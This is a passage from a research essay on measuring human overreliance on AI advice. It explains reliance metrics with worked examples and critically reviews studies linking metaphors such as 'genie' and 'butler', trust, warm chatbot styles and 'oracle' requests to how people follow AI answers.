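If someone guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, the AI says 20,000, and the person settles on 15,000, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. The weight is the same whether the true figure is 20,000 or 8,000. An average of 0.5 could also come from people who always move halfway to the AI's answer, or from people who adopt its answer half the time and ignore it otherwise.

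Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that take correctness into account. They leave out every question on which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at first, because those cases can't show whom the person relied on. **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers the questions that the person got wrong at first and the AI got right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

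**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers the questions that the person got right at first and the AI got wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct refusals to switch}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

A low RAIR indicates underreliance and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Researchers need to measure both because one can improve at the expense of the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so measuring RAIR alone would have made them look successful.

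### A worked example

Here is an invented example. Three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each answer 100 two-choice questions with help from an AI. Before they see the advice, they all do equally well:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right at first** | 48 | 12 |
| **Person wrong at first** | 32 | 8 |

The AI gets 80 questions right, and Ana, Ben and Cleo each get 60 right on their own. Ana always follows the AI, Cleo never changes her answer, and Ben decides case by case. Ben makes the correct choice in 24 of the 32 cases where only the AI is right and in 9 of the 12 where only he is. None of them changes an answer when the AI gave the same one.

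| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 80 | 81 | 60 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 83% | 56% |
| Switching rate, out of 44 disagreements | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| AI's 20 errors that appear in the final answers | 100% | 55% | 40% |
| RAIR | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| RSR | 0% | 75% | 100% |

Ana and Ben have nearly the same number of right answers, but Ana has made no attempt to tell good advice from bad. This would matter if the company replaced the AI with a worse one. Suppose the new AI gets only 48 questions right, 28 that the person also gets right and 20 that the person gets wrong, while the person gets another 32 right that the AI gets wrong. Ana's score falls to 48, while Ben's falls to 67 if his two ratios stay the same, which is still better than he or the AI would do alone.

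The fourth row of the second table shows a common measure of overreliance, the share of the AI's errors that end up in people's final answers. By this measure, Cleo overrelies on the AI 40% of the time, although she has never taken its advice, because she made eight of the same mistakes on her own. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies counted shared mistakes as overreliance in this way.

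According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person does better than the AI alone only when the errors they catch outnumber the pieces of good advice they reject. Ben catches 9 errors and rejects 8 pieces of good advice, so his careful choices gain him only one question over the AI. If he had rejected two more pieces of good advice, he would have done better to copy Ana.

#### Telling good advice from bad

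Adding the two ratios is an easy way to check whether someone can tell good advice from bad at all. If a person switches at random, say 30% of the time, they will accept 30% of the good advice and reject 70% of the bad. RAIR and RSR will add up to about 100%, however often the person switches. Ana's ratios add up to exactly 100%, as do Cleo's, while Ben's add up to 150%.

The hotel-review results look less favourable under this check than Schemmer and colleagues concluded. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had an RSR of 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was 30%, so they also rejected 70% of the right advice. Apparently they were just reluctant to switch. Among participants who also saw the highlighted words, RAIR was 39% and RSR was 69%, which add up to 108%, so the improvement may be real but is small.

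*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the points people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom from those they lose by following it on the wrong questions. The highest possible score in the example is 92, because the person and the AI are both wrong on the other 8 questions. Ben switches 27 times and would have scored 87 if every switch had been correct, so he loses 5 points by switching too seldom and 6 by switching on the wrong questions. Ana loses 12 points, all by switching too often.

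These figures assume that a perfectly rational person would always know who was right, which overstates what such a person could know. Guo and colleagues' definition only requires the person to make the best use of the available information, but they treat perfect knowledge as an upper limit when they reanalyse real experiments. In one of these experiments, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering their trust across the board would have done little good.

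If people who picture a genie overrely on the AI most in its weakest subjects, they should have a high RAIR and a low RSR in those subjects, like Ana. Researchers can test this by calculating both ratios separately for each subject.

People who picture AI as a butler are likely to leave out facts it needs. An experiment that shows everyone the same prepared advice can't detect this mistake, because the participants never write a request.

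### Confidence in an answer and the model's accuracy

Researchers can ask people how likely they think a particular AI answer is to be correct, instead of watching whether they switch. This is more precise than asking whether they trust AI, because researchers can compare these estimates with how often such answers are right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o with the models' own confidence, meaning the probability each model assigned to its answer. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

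The researchers used two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, they sorted the answers into bins by confidence, found the gap in each bin, and weighted it by the number of answers in that bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose someone is 90% sure of 50 answers and 60% sure of another 50, and gets 60% of each set right. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.15.

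The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), captures how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the probability that the person was more confident in the right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly gives 1.

A person can do very well on ECE and badly on AUC. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and Ana says she is 80% sure of every answer it gives her. Her ECE is zero because she knows how accurate the AI is overall, but her AUC is 0.5 because she can't tell which answers to check.

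Steyvers and colleagues found that participants did poorly on both measures when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Participants' confidence was much further from the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence was, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly overconfident. Their AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

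The choice of questions may have inflated the measured overconfidence. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have looked overconfident on this set. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on how high people's confidence is overall.

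Participants also knew little about the subjects they were asked about. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Being less confident in the model would not have helped them much, because they had no better answers of their own.

Companies have since replaced all three models, so the exact figures are out of date. A model's own confidence is still an imperfect standard. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Researchers should therefore compare people's confidence with how often the model is right, even if they also record the model's own confidence.

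### When no right answer exists

All these measures require someone to know the right answer. But people also ask chatbots for help with essays, advice on their careers and relationships, and answers that nobody could check. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have done very little to develop measures of appropriate reliance for generative AI, where people rarely face a simple choice between accepting and rejecting an answer.

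For a long text that is partly right, researchers can plant errors and see what people correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes scoring this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell true statements from false ones from how readily they object. The hit rate $H$ is the share of errors they correct, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of true statements they wrongly change:

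$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means the person lets more pass.

Suppose two editors check a text with 10 errors and 40 true statements. One corrects 8 errors but changes 8 true statements. The other corrects 5 errors and changes 2 true statements. Their $d'$ scores are almost the same, at about 1.7 and 1.6, but their $c$ scores are 0 and 0.8. They are about equally good at spotting errors, but the second editor needs more evidence before objecting. On this account, people overrely on AI when they are too lenient for the stakes. The second editor's leniency may be fine for a list of films to watch, but not for a leaflet on drug doses.

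Planting errors doesn't help with a question such as whether to take a new job. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest looking at what happens to the user instead. If a person relies on the AI and achieves their goal, they relied on it appropriately. If they rely on it and fail, they relied on it too much. Underreliance means going without the AI and failing when using it would have brought success. For advice about life decisions, researchers might have to wait days or weeks to see the outcome.

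Judging reliance by how people's decisions turn out is sensible, but a single case is weak evidence. Someone may take a job on a chatbot's advice and hate it because a new manager arrived the following month. The advice could still have been good. And nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Researchers can get round both problems by randomly giving some people access to the chatbot and comparing the two groups on outcomes chosen in advance. This shows whether access helped on average, but not who relied on the chatbot too much.

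Researchers could also vary the advice, randomly giving half their participants an AI argument for one side of a dilemma and the other half an argument for the opposite side. If both groups move towards the side the AI argued for, the AI has influenced them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgments even though the advice was inconsistent. Influence alone wouldn't show that people gave in too easily, since there may be good arguments on both sides, so researchers could include some plainly bad arguments and see whether people resist those.

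Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring reliance in writing tasks by how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, for instance by counting edits. But someone who reads a good draft carefully and leaves it unchanged gets the same score as someone who never reads it.

It therefore helps to record whether people check the AI's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and recorded their web searches and clicks on sources. One way of displaying the AI's uncertainty led people to check less but not to agree with the AI more often, so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the change.

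Companies have many chat logs, but the logs are limited evidence of whether users check an AI's answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users type next but mostly leave out what users believe and what they go on to do. A user who says "thanks" and closes the window may be about to act on the answer or to look it up elsewhere.

### When the AI gets better

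As AI becomes more accurate, behaviour that used to be sensible can become underreliance. Suppose the AI in the invented example improves while the three people stay the same. It now gets 92 questions right. Both the AI and the person get 56 right, only the AI gets 36, only the person gets 4, and neither gets the other 4. Ana scores 92 by following the AI blindly. Ben, whose ratios are still 75%, scores 86, which is six below the AI he used to beat by one. To beat it now while still overruling it on 3 of the 4 questions that only he gets right, he would have to accept its advice on at least 34 of the 36 that only it gets right.

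Ana still has an RSR of 0%, which looks like complete overreliance. Whether she is doing anything wrong depends on whether she could have recognised the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, from random errors, which they can't. If all the errors are random and the AI is better than she is on average, her best policy is to follow it every time, even though each wrong answer she accepts will look like overreliance in hindsight.

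He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is more accurate than humans. By that definition, people can overrely on AI in fewer tasks as it improves. But the system should be compared with the particular person using it. A tax adviser who accepts a chatbot's answer about tax may be overrelying on it, even if a client who accepts the same answer is not.

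Better AI also makes overreliance harder to measure, because it makes fewer mistakes. With only four cases where the person is right and the AI wrong, a single answer moves RSR by 25 points. Researchers therefore choose questions that the AI gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did when they cut its accuracy from 86% to 50%. But people who reasonably expect an AI to be right nine times out of ten will then look too trusting, because they have seen an unusually bad sample of its work. Such studies are good for comparing groups who see the same questions, but they can't show how often people are misled in everyday use unless the researchers weight the results by how often the AI is wrong in practice.

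Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measurement will matter more as AI becomes more capable, because its remaining errors will be more convincing. With AGI, the usual ratios might stop working. If AGI were better than people at nearly everything, people would rarely be right about a question it got wrong, so there would be few cases from which to calculate RSR. Researchers also couldn't count its errors on questions that no human could check. They could still plant errors and see whether anyone noticed.

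## Do these pictures make people rely on AI too much?

If picturing AI as a genie makes people rely on it too much, it presumably does so by making them trust it more. Someone who thinks AI can do nearly anything would trust its answers and act on them without checking. But a person could call AI a genie and not trust it, or trust a chatbot and still check its answers. Most studies cover only some of these steps, and many find correlations without showing causation.

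### Which metaphors go with trust

Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors for AI from nearly 12,000 Americans. They asked the same people whether AI would produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe to use, and combined the answers into a trust score. They also asked how willing people were to do things such as rely on AI's information or share their feelings with it. The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates how well each factor predicts an outcome while holding the other factors constant.

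The researchers added factors to their analysis in stages. Age, gender, race, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The metaphor groups added 3 percentage points, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness added another 6. In their abstract, the researchers write that metaphors and perceptions "strongly predict" trust and give the total of 21%, but more than half of that comes from the first stage, which included neither. You can predict very little about how much someone trusts AI from knowing only that they compared it to a brain and not a robot.

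With every factor included, the model gives these differences for seven of the metaphor groups, in points on a five-point scale for trust and a seven-point scale for willingness:

| Metaphor | Trust in AI | Willingness to adopt AI |
|---|---|---|
| God | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| Brain | +0.15 | +0.23 |
| Tool | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Assistant | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Genie | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Search engine | −0.10 | −0.15 |
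| Thief | −0.60 | −0.69 |

People who compared AI to a genie trusted it no more than others did, although that picture should produce extra trust. They were slightly less willing to adopt it, but with so many metaphors and two outcomes, a couple of differences this small should turn up by chance. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless warn that the genie metaphor raises concerns about overreliance, and suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool. It may well be, but people who said "tool" trusted AI about as much as people who said "genie", so the study's figures give no reason to expect that thinking of AI as a tool would make people less trusting.

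The model holds warmth and competence constant, which could hide an effect of the genie metaphor. If people trust a genie because genies are powerful, that effect would show up under competence instead. This seems to happen with "assistant", which predicted more trust when the researchers left out the warmth and competence scores, as did "friend", "teacher" and "library". But they don't name "genie" among the metaphors that stood out in that simpler model either. A better defence of the prediction is that the genie group also includes wizards and fortune tellers, and most people don't consider fortune tellers reliable.

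The results for "god" fit the prediction better. Several people in this group wrote that AI knows everything, which is closer to the belief in unlimited ability than some of the genie group's answers. The group trusted AI a little more than others did and was noticeably more willing to adopt it. But it included only 141 people, and at least one of them called AI a threat to human existence.

Warmth and competence predicted trust much better than any metaphor group. Going from the least to the most warm metaphor in the dataset was associated with 1.26 more points of trust, compared with 1.23 for competence and only 0.24 for human-likeness. But the trust questions overlap with the warmth and competence ratings. Asking whether AI will have a positive effect on most people is similar to asking whether it is warm, and asking whether its output is accurate is close to asking whether it is competent.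 Someone who likes AI will probably choose a flattering metaphor and also agree with flattering statements about it, so these results don't show that picturing AI as kind and capable, like a butler, makes people trust it more.

Experience with AI may also shape both how people picture it and how much they trust it. How often people used AI was the strongest single predictor of trust, at 1.54 points. Somebody who has had a year of good results from a chatbot may trust it and call it an assistant because of those results. Cheng and colleagues surveyed each person only once, and they say their data can't establish causation.

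### Believing that AI is intelligent

A trust score is also weak evidence of whether people follow advice. In *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 people rated an LLM's capacity for various mental states, then made decisions they could revise after seeing an LLM's advice. People who credited the LLM with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions, took less. The study also found strong evidence against a positive link between believing an LLM is conscious and taking its advice.

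Calling a chatbot "human-like" can mean believing that it has feelings or believing that it can reason and plan. On this evidence, only the second belief is associated with taking its advice. People who picture AI as a genie and people who picture it as a butler both hold some version of that belief. The genie picture is the more extreme version, so if the relationship continues to hold at that extreme, people who picture a genie should take the most advice.

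People who take more of an AI's advice might be right to do so, since this is overreliance only when the advice is wrong. Testing whether these pictures make people rely on AI too much therefore requires a study that measures how often people follow right and wrong answers separately.

### Trust and checking

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne did this in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) with 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The researchers picked questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress, but the chatbot chose a species of mosquito. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. They could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

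The chance to check did not get rid of overreliance. An increase of one standard deviation in a person's trust in chatbots roughly doubled the odds that they would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, and raised those odds by about 70% when it was right. Higher trust therefore helped people on the questions the chatbot got right, hurt them on the ones it got wrong, and made no clear difference to their overall scores. These results are consistent with people differing in how readily they follow the chatbot but not in how well they choose when to follow it.

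Most of the 199 people either visited ordinary websites on all six questions (82 people) or never did (63). People with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit such sites or consult another AI system, but more likely to ask the same chatbot again. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked, which is unsurprising, since people check because they don't know whether it is right.

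Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing attitudes, such as prior trust, drive the decision to check. But they measured trust after the six questions. People who looked up all six answers had a good chance of discovering that half were wrong, which would have given them a strong reason to report less trust. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, which would explain some of the relationship between the two. Repeating the experiment but asking about trust a week beforehand could settle this.

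How hard people thought the question was for the chatbot predicted agreement even better than trust did. Those who thought it was hard were far less likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The timing is a problem here too, because participants gave this rating after answering, and some may have called the question hard to justify rejecting the answer. Still, this is the belief that most needs testing in people who picture AI as a genie. Someone who thinks AI has no weak subjects would think no question is too hard for it, and so would never have a particular reason to look something up.

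#### A warm chatbot

In the same experiment, the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to a neutral chatbot. The other half got the same answers in a friendlier style, with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". Because of the random assignment, any difference between the groups should be an effect of the style or chance, which is not true of the results on trust.

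The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, but it had no detectable effect on whether they checked. Yazan and colleagues regard this combination as a subtle route to overreliance.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The warm style's estimated effect on agreement was nearly as large for right answers as for wrong ones (0.66 against 0.72 on the statistical model's scale), and the effect for right answers only just missed statistical significance. So the style may make people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style didn't clearly reduce the number of questions people got right, perhaps because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong one. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment compared the warm chatbot with one that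 people already found fairly warm.

The experiment is suggestive but indirect evidence about the butler conception, because it varied the chatbot's friendliness rather than directly changing how people pictured it. People may follow a friendly chatbot because its manner encourages them to picture a loyal servant, or because they find it awkward to contradict something so cheerful.

### Using AI as an oracle

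All the questions so far had right answers. People also ask chatbots whether to leave a job or a partner, and their picture of AI may matter most here, because nobody can look up the answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people ask such questions. It defines using an LLM as an oracle as asking it to supply a judgment or decision on a personal matter, instead of asking for help in reaching one's own. (Myra Cheng also led the metaphor study.)

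They divide personal requests into four tasks, each with an oracle version and an alternative:

| Task | Oracle version | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: says what a friend's message means | Contextualizer: gives several things it could mean |
| Judging | Evaluator: says whether the boss was unfair | Deliberator: sets out what bears on the question |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: picks a plan for the evening | Strategist: lists some options |
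| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: writes the apology | Editor: improves the user's own draft |

An LLM then sorted people's messages into these eight roles, or into none if the message was a factual question, a piece of code, a story or anything else that wasn't a personal request. In a test on 219 messages, its labels matched those of each of two human experts a little over 70% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. It used the interpreter label too often. The two experts agreed with that label for only 30% and 47% of the messages that received it, though they put many of the mislabelled messages under another oracle role.

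#### What 52 people's chat histories show

The researchers recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had them run their whole chat history through an analysis tool. The tool sent back labels and totals but not the conversations. The data covered 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, about 22% of which were personal requests.

When people wanted to understand or judge something, they nearly always asked for an answer rather than considerations. When they wanted to act, their requests were more evenly split. The same people shifted towards the oracle versions over time, and the odds that a personal request took this form rose by 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict half the time one year would do so about 58% of the time the next.

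Oracle requests did not clearly grow as a share of everything people typed, partly because participants asked for less ghost-writing. The share did grow when writing tasks were excluded. The number of messages per person doubled each year, so the number of oracle requests more than doubled. The researchers also analysed public chat logs from April 2023 to May 2024 and found no overall trend in the share of oracle requests, although requests for interpretation became more common.

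We shouldn't generalise much from 52 people. Of the 932 who began the screening survey, 139 qualified, and fewer than half of those provided their data. They were heavy users who were willing to share records of their private questions, and they may have been unusually inclined to ask a chatbot what to do.

#### What the 52 people thought they were doing

Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common uses, 49% of the time that person had left it out or ranked it near the bottom, compared with 19% for the alternatives. Across the group, "decision-maker" was the most common role in the data but came third in participants' reports, while "deliberator" came second in their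 reports but second to last in the data.

The gap matters to anyone who would use a questionnaire to find out who overrelies on AI, but the survey's wording probably exaggerates it. The survey described the deliberator role as help with getting more information to make a judgment. Someone who had asked a chatbot about mortgage rates could reasonably choose that role, but the LLM classifier would have labeled the message a factual question and not counted it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants and the classifier may have understood the roles differently.

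Ninety-two percent of participants agreed that the report on their use was accurate, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One felt "a little gross" about asking the AI what to do more often than asking it for help working things out. Another attributed this habit to self-doubt, and a third said they handed decisions to AI mainly when stressed. Nineteen said they intended to use AI less as an oracle, while seven wanted to use AI more and six planned no change. The researchers didn't follow up to see whether anyone's use changed.

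Some of the discomfort may have come from the tool's labels. It called oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of a high score on the first. Asked about their overall use of AI, 25 people said it was about right and 23 said it was more than they would like. Only six leaned towards an AI that tells them what to do, while 22 leaned towards one that helps them reach their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance.

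The histories don't show whether people ask AI for verdicts because they think it knows everything, since "oracle" is the researchers' word for a way of phrasing a request. Participants gave more mundane reasons for taking personal questions to AI. Eighty-one percent said it was available when they needed it, 65% that it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% that it felt less judgmental. People could have any of these reasons without believing that AI knows everything.

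The histories also don't show whether people followed the answers. It is normal to ask a friend "Should I take the job?" and then ignore the answer. The study is about how people ask, which may or may not lead to reliance.

#### Asking an AI and asking a person

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment with 520 people to test whether people ask differently when they think they are talking to an AI rather than a person. Each participant chose a real decision they were facing, such as whether to ask for a raise or contact a lost friend, and wrote an opening message about it. The researchers then told half of them that they would discuss it with an AI, and the other half that they would discuss it with another participant. In fact, everyone talked to an LLM. For the second group, the researchers instructed the LLM to play a human and added delays to make it more convincing.

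People who thought they were talking to an AI made oracle requests in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who thought they were talking to a person. About 65% of the first group made at least one, compared with 51% of the second. Excluding the 68 people who hadn't believed they had a human partner didn't change the conclusion.

The researchers point out that the two groups differed in more than the label, because an LLM playing a fellow participant writes differently from one playing itself. It might sympathize instead of giving advice, and a person who has just received sympathy is less likely to reply, "So which should I do?" The researchers tried to limit this problem by looking only at each person's second message, which came after a single reply. The gap remained (16.9% against 7.9%), but one reply is enough to set the tone of a conversation.

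Before the conversation, people in the AI group also gave a metaphor for AI. An LLM rated each metaphor for warmth, and an increase of one standard deviation in warmth went with 55% higher odds of making at least one oracle request. This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking a butler-like picture with a behaviour. But the researchers didn't assign the metaphors, so the link is a correlation even though it comes from an experiment. The metaphors were also rated only for warmth and positivity, not competence, so the result is little evidence about the genie. And none of the individual differences that the researchers had named in advance as possible predictors of oracle requests predicted them, which is a reason to want a second study before believing the warmth result.

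The experiment also recorded which way people were leaning before and after the conversation. People who made an oracle request changed their position more than people who didn't. The AI label led people to make many more of these requests, but the AI group didn't change position detectably more on average than the group that thought it was talking to a person. Perhaps undecided people were more likely to ask for a verdict and also moved further. Both groups found their partner about equally trustworthy.

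How a chatbot behaves also affects how often people make oracle requests. The researchers counted these requests in an earlier three-week trial, in which 1,015 people were randomly assigned a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Because the assignment was random, the difference of about one percentage point is an effect of the chatbot's behavior. Some of what looks like the influence of people's picture of AI may therefore be a response to how their chatbot behaves.

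### Changing the picture

To show that a picture of AI causes reliance, researchers have to give different people different pictures and see what they do. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did this with three videos, each under five minutes. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and gave the same basic account of how LLMs learn from data. Only the middle differed. One video explained how an LLM produces text, one described the tasks it is good for, and one presented it as a possible social companion with intentions of its own.

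In the first experiment, in November 2024, 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then used a seven-point scale to rate how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired. People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings on average (2.76) than everyone else (2.40). They rated LLMs higher on thought and emotion, but not on bodily sensation. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video referred to, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard.

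Believing that LLMs had more of a mind did not make these people trust them more. Viewers of the companion video trusted LLMs' output least, at 4.31 out of 7, and viewers of the tool video trusted it most, at 4.77. The other two groups fell in between. Colombatto and colleagues similarly found that people who believed more strongly that an LLM has feelings were not more likely to take its advice. The video result also goes against the common worry that making AI sound like a friend is the surest way to make people believe what it says.

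#### Beliefs changed, but reliance mostly didn't

The second experiment, in August 2025, tested reliance. After the videos, 604 new participants answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a response to each from an invented LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were right. Half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

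The companion video changed beliefs about LLMs' minds again, much as it had nine months earlier. But the share of questions on which people chose Theta's answer was almost the same in every group:

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

People who ignored Theta would still have agreed with it on about half the questions by chance, so a rate of 75% means that participants took its answer in roughly half the cases where they would otherwise have chosen differently. A video could therefore have raised or lowered reliance substantially, but none had a detectable effect. The experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

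The machine video did make one difference. When Theta contradicted itself, agreement with it fell from 85% to 62% across all the groups, but from 87% to 57% among people who had watched the machine video. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant.

That may be so, but the extra vigilance didn't help in this experiment. Theta's self-contradictory responses were right exactly as often as its consistent ones, so by rejecting more of them people gave up as many right answers as wrong ones. Outside the laboratory, a response that contradicts itself is probably more likely to be wrong, so noticing the contradiction would be useful. The machine video made people more responsive to a warning sign, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

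A few minutes of using Theta, an unreliable LLM, also undid some of the videos' effect on people's beliefs. Viewers of the companion and tool videos who had already answered the eight questions with Theta's help credited LLMs with less ability to think than viewers who hadn't yet used it.

#### Why the videos may have failed to change reliance

One explanation is that the way people picture AI has little effect on how much they rely on it. Someone who doesn't know how long food takes to reach the stomach will probably accept an answer that comes with a plausible explanation, whether they think of the AI as a companion or a machine.

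The videos may also have changed the wrong belief. They mainly affected whether people thought LLMs have minds, and the effect was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The prediction about the genie concerns the belief that AI can do nearly anything, which none of the videos encouraged. A companion has some of a butler's warmth, but people don't expect a companion to do tasks for them. So the experiment is decent evidence that seeing AI as more of a person doesn't increase reliance on it for factual questions, but poor evidence about whether seeing AI as a genie does.

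An earlier experiment had more success with a more specific message. In *Influencing Human-AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI Can Increase Perceived Trustworthiness, Empathy and Effectiveness*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told people that the chatbot they were about to use had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who came to see it as caring found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job, although the chatbot was the same for all three messages. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated chatbot.

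The two results are compatible. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people about one chatbot and asked for their opinion of it. The second experiment showed people videos about LLMs in general and measured whether they chose an LLM's answers. It seems easier to change what people say about an AI than what they do with its answers. Believing that a chatbot cares might still affect how much people rely on it where caring is relevant, such as for relationship advice, but neither experiment measured whether people followed such advice.

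### How much of the prediction survives

There is no direct evidence for the simple prediction that people who picture AI as a genie trust it more and so follow it when it is wrong. People who call AI a genie don't trust it more than others do. There is better evidence that people take more of an AI's advice when they think it is intelligent, and accept more of its wrong answers when they think the question is easy for it. The genie conception should encourage both beliefs. But this evidence is correlational, and none of these studies measured both the genie conception and reliance. No one has tested the most distinctive part of the prediction, that the harm should be greatest in the subjects where AI is weakest.

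The evidence that picturing AI as a butler increases trust is slightly stronger, but the evidence that it increases reliance is not. Warm metaphors are associated with more trust and more requests for a verdict, and a chatbot's warm manner may make people more likely to agree with it, even when it is wrong. However, the one experiment that assigned people to picture AI as a companion found no increase in reliance. None of these studies counted what people left out of their requests, which is where picturing AI as a butler should do the most harm.

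A designer who wants to reduce overreliance would therefore do better to start by finding out whether users know which questions the system tends to get wrong than by replacing one metaphor with another.

No experiment seems to have given people a genie or butler picture of AGI and measured the effects. Those effects might be larger than the chatbot results suggest. People who had watched a video about LLMs could test its claims against Theta's answers, and some of their beliefs weakened within minutes. Nobody has used an AGI, so people who picture one as a genie have had no such chance to test that picture.

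## How the picture changes people's reaction to errors

People who expect a great deal of AI will eventually see it make an error. Assimilation theory predicts that their high expectations will make them judge the error more leniently, while contrast theory predicts that those expectations will make them judge it more harshly.

Numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose a chatbot's work deserves a mark of $P$ and the user expected $E$. The mark they give, $J$, is then roughly

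$$J = P + w(E - P)$$

where $w$ is positive under assimilation and negative under contrast. If the work deserves 6 out of 10, a user who expected 9 will give it 7 when $w$ is one third and 5 when $w$ is minus one third. The formula is a simplification, but it shows why a drop in someone's opinion doesn't prove contrast. A user who goes from 9 to 7 has come down two points and is still one point too generous. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to give people different expectations of the same service and compare the marks they end up giving.

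### The same service under four metaphors

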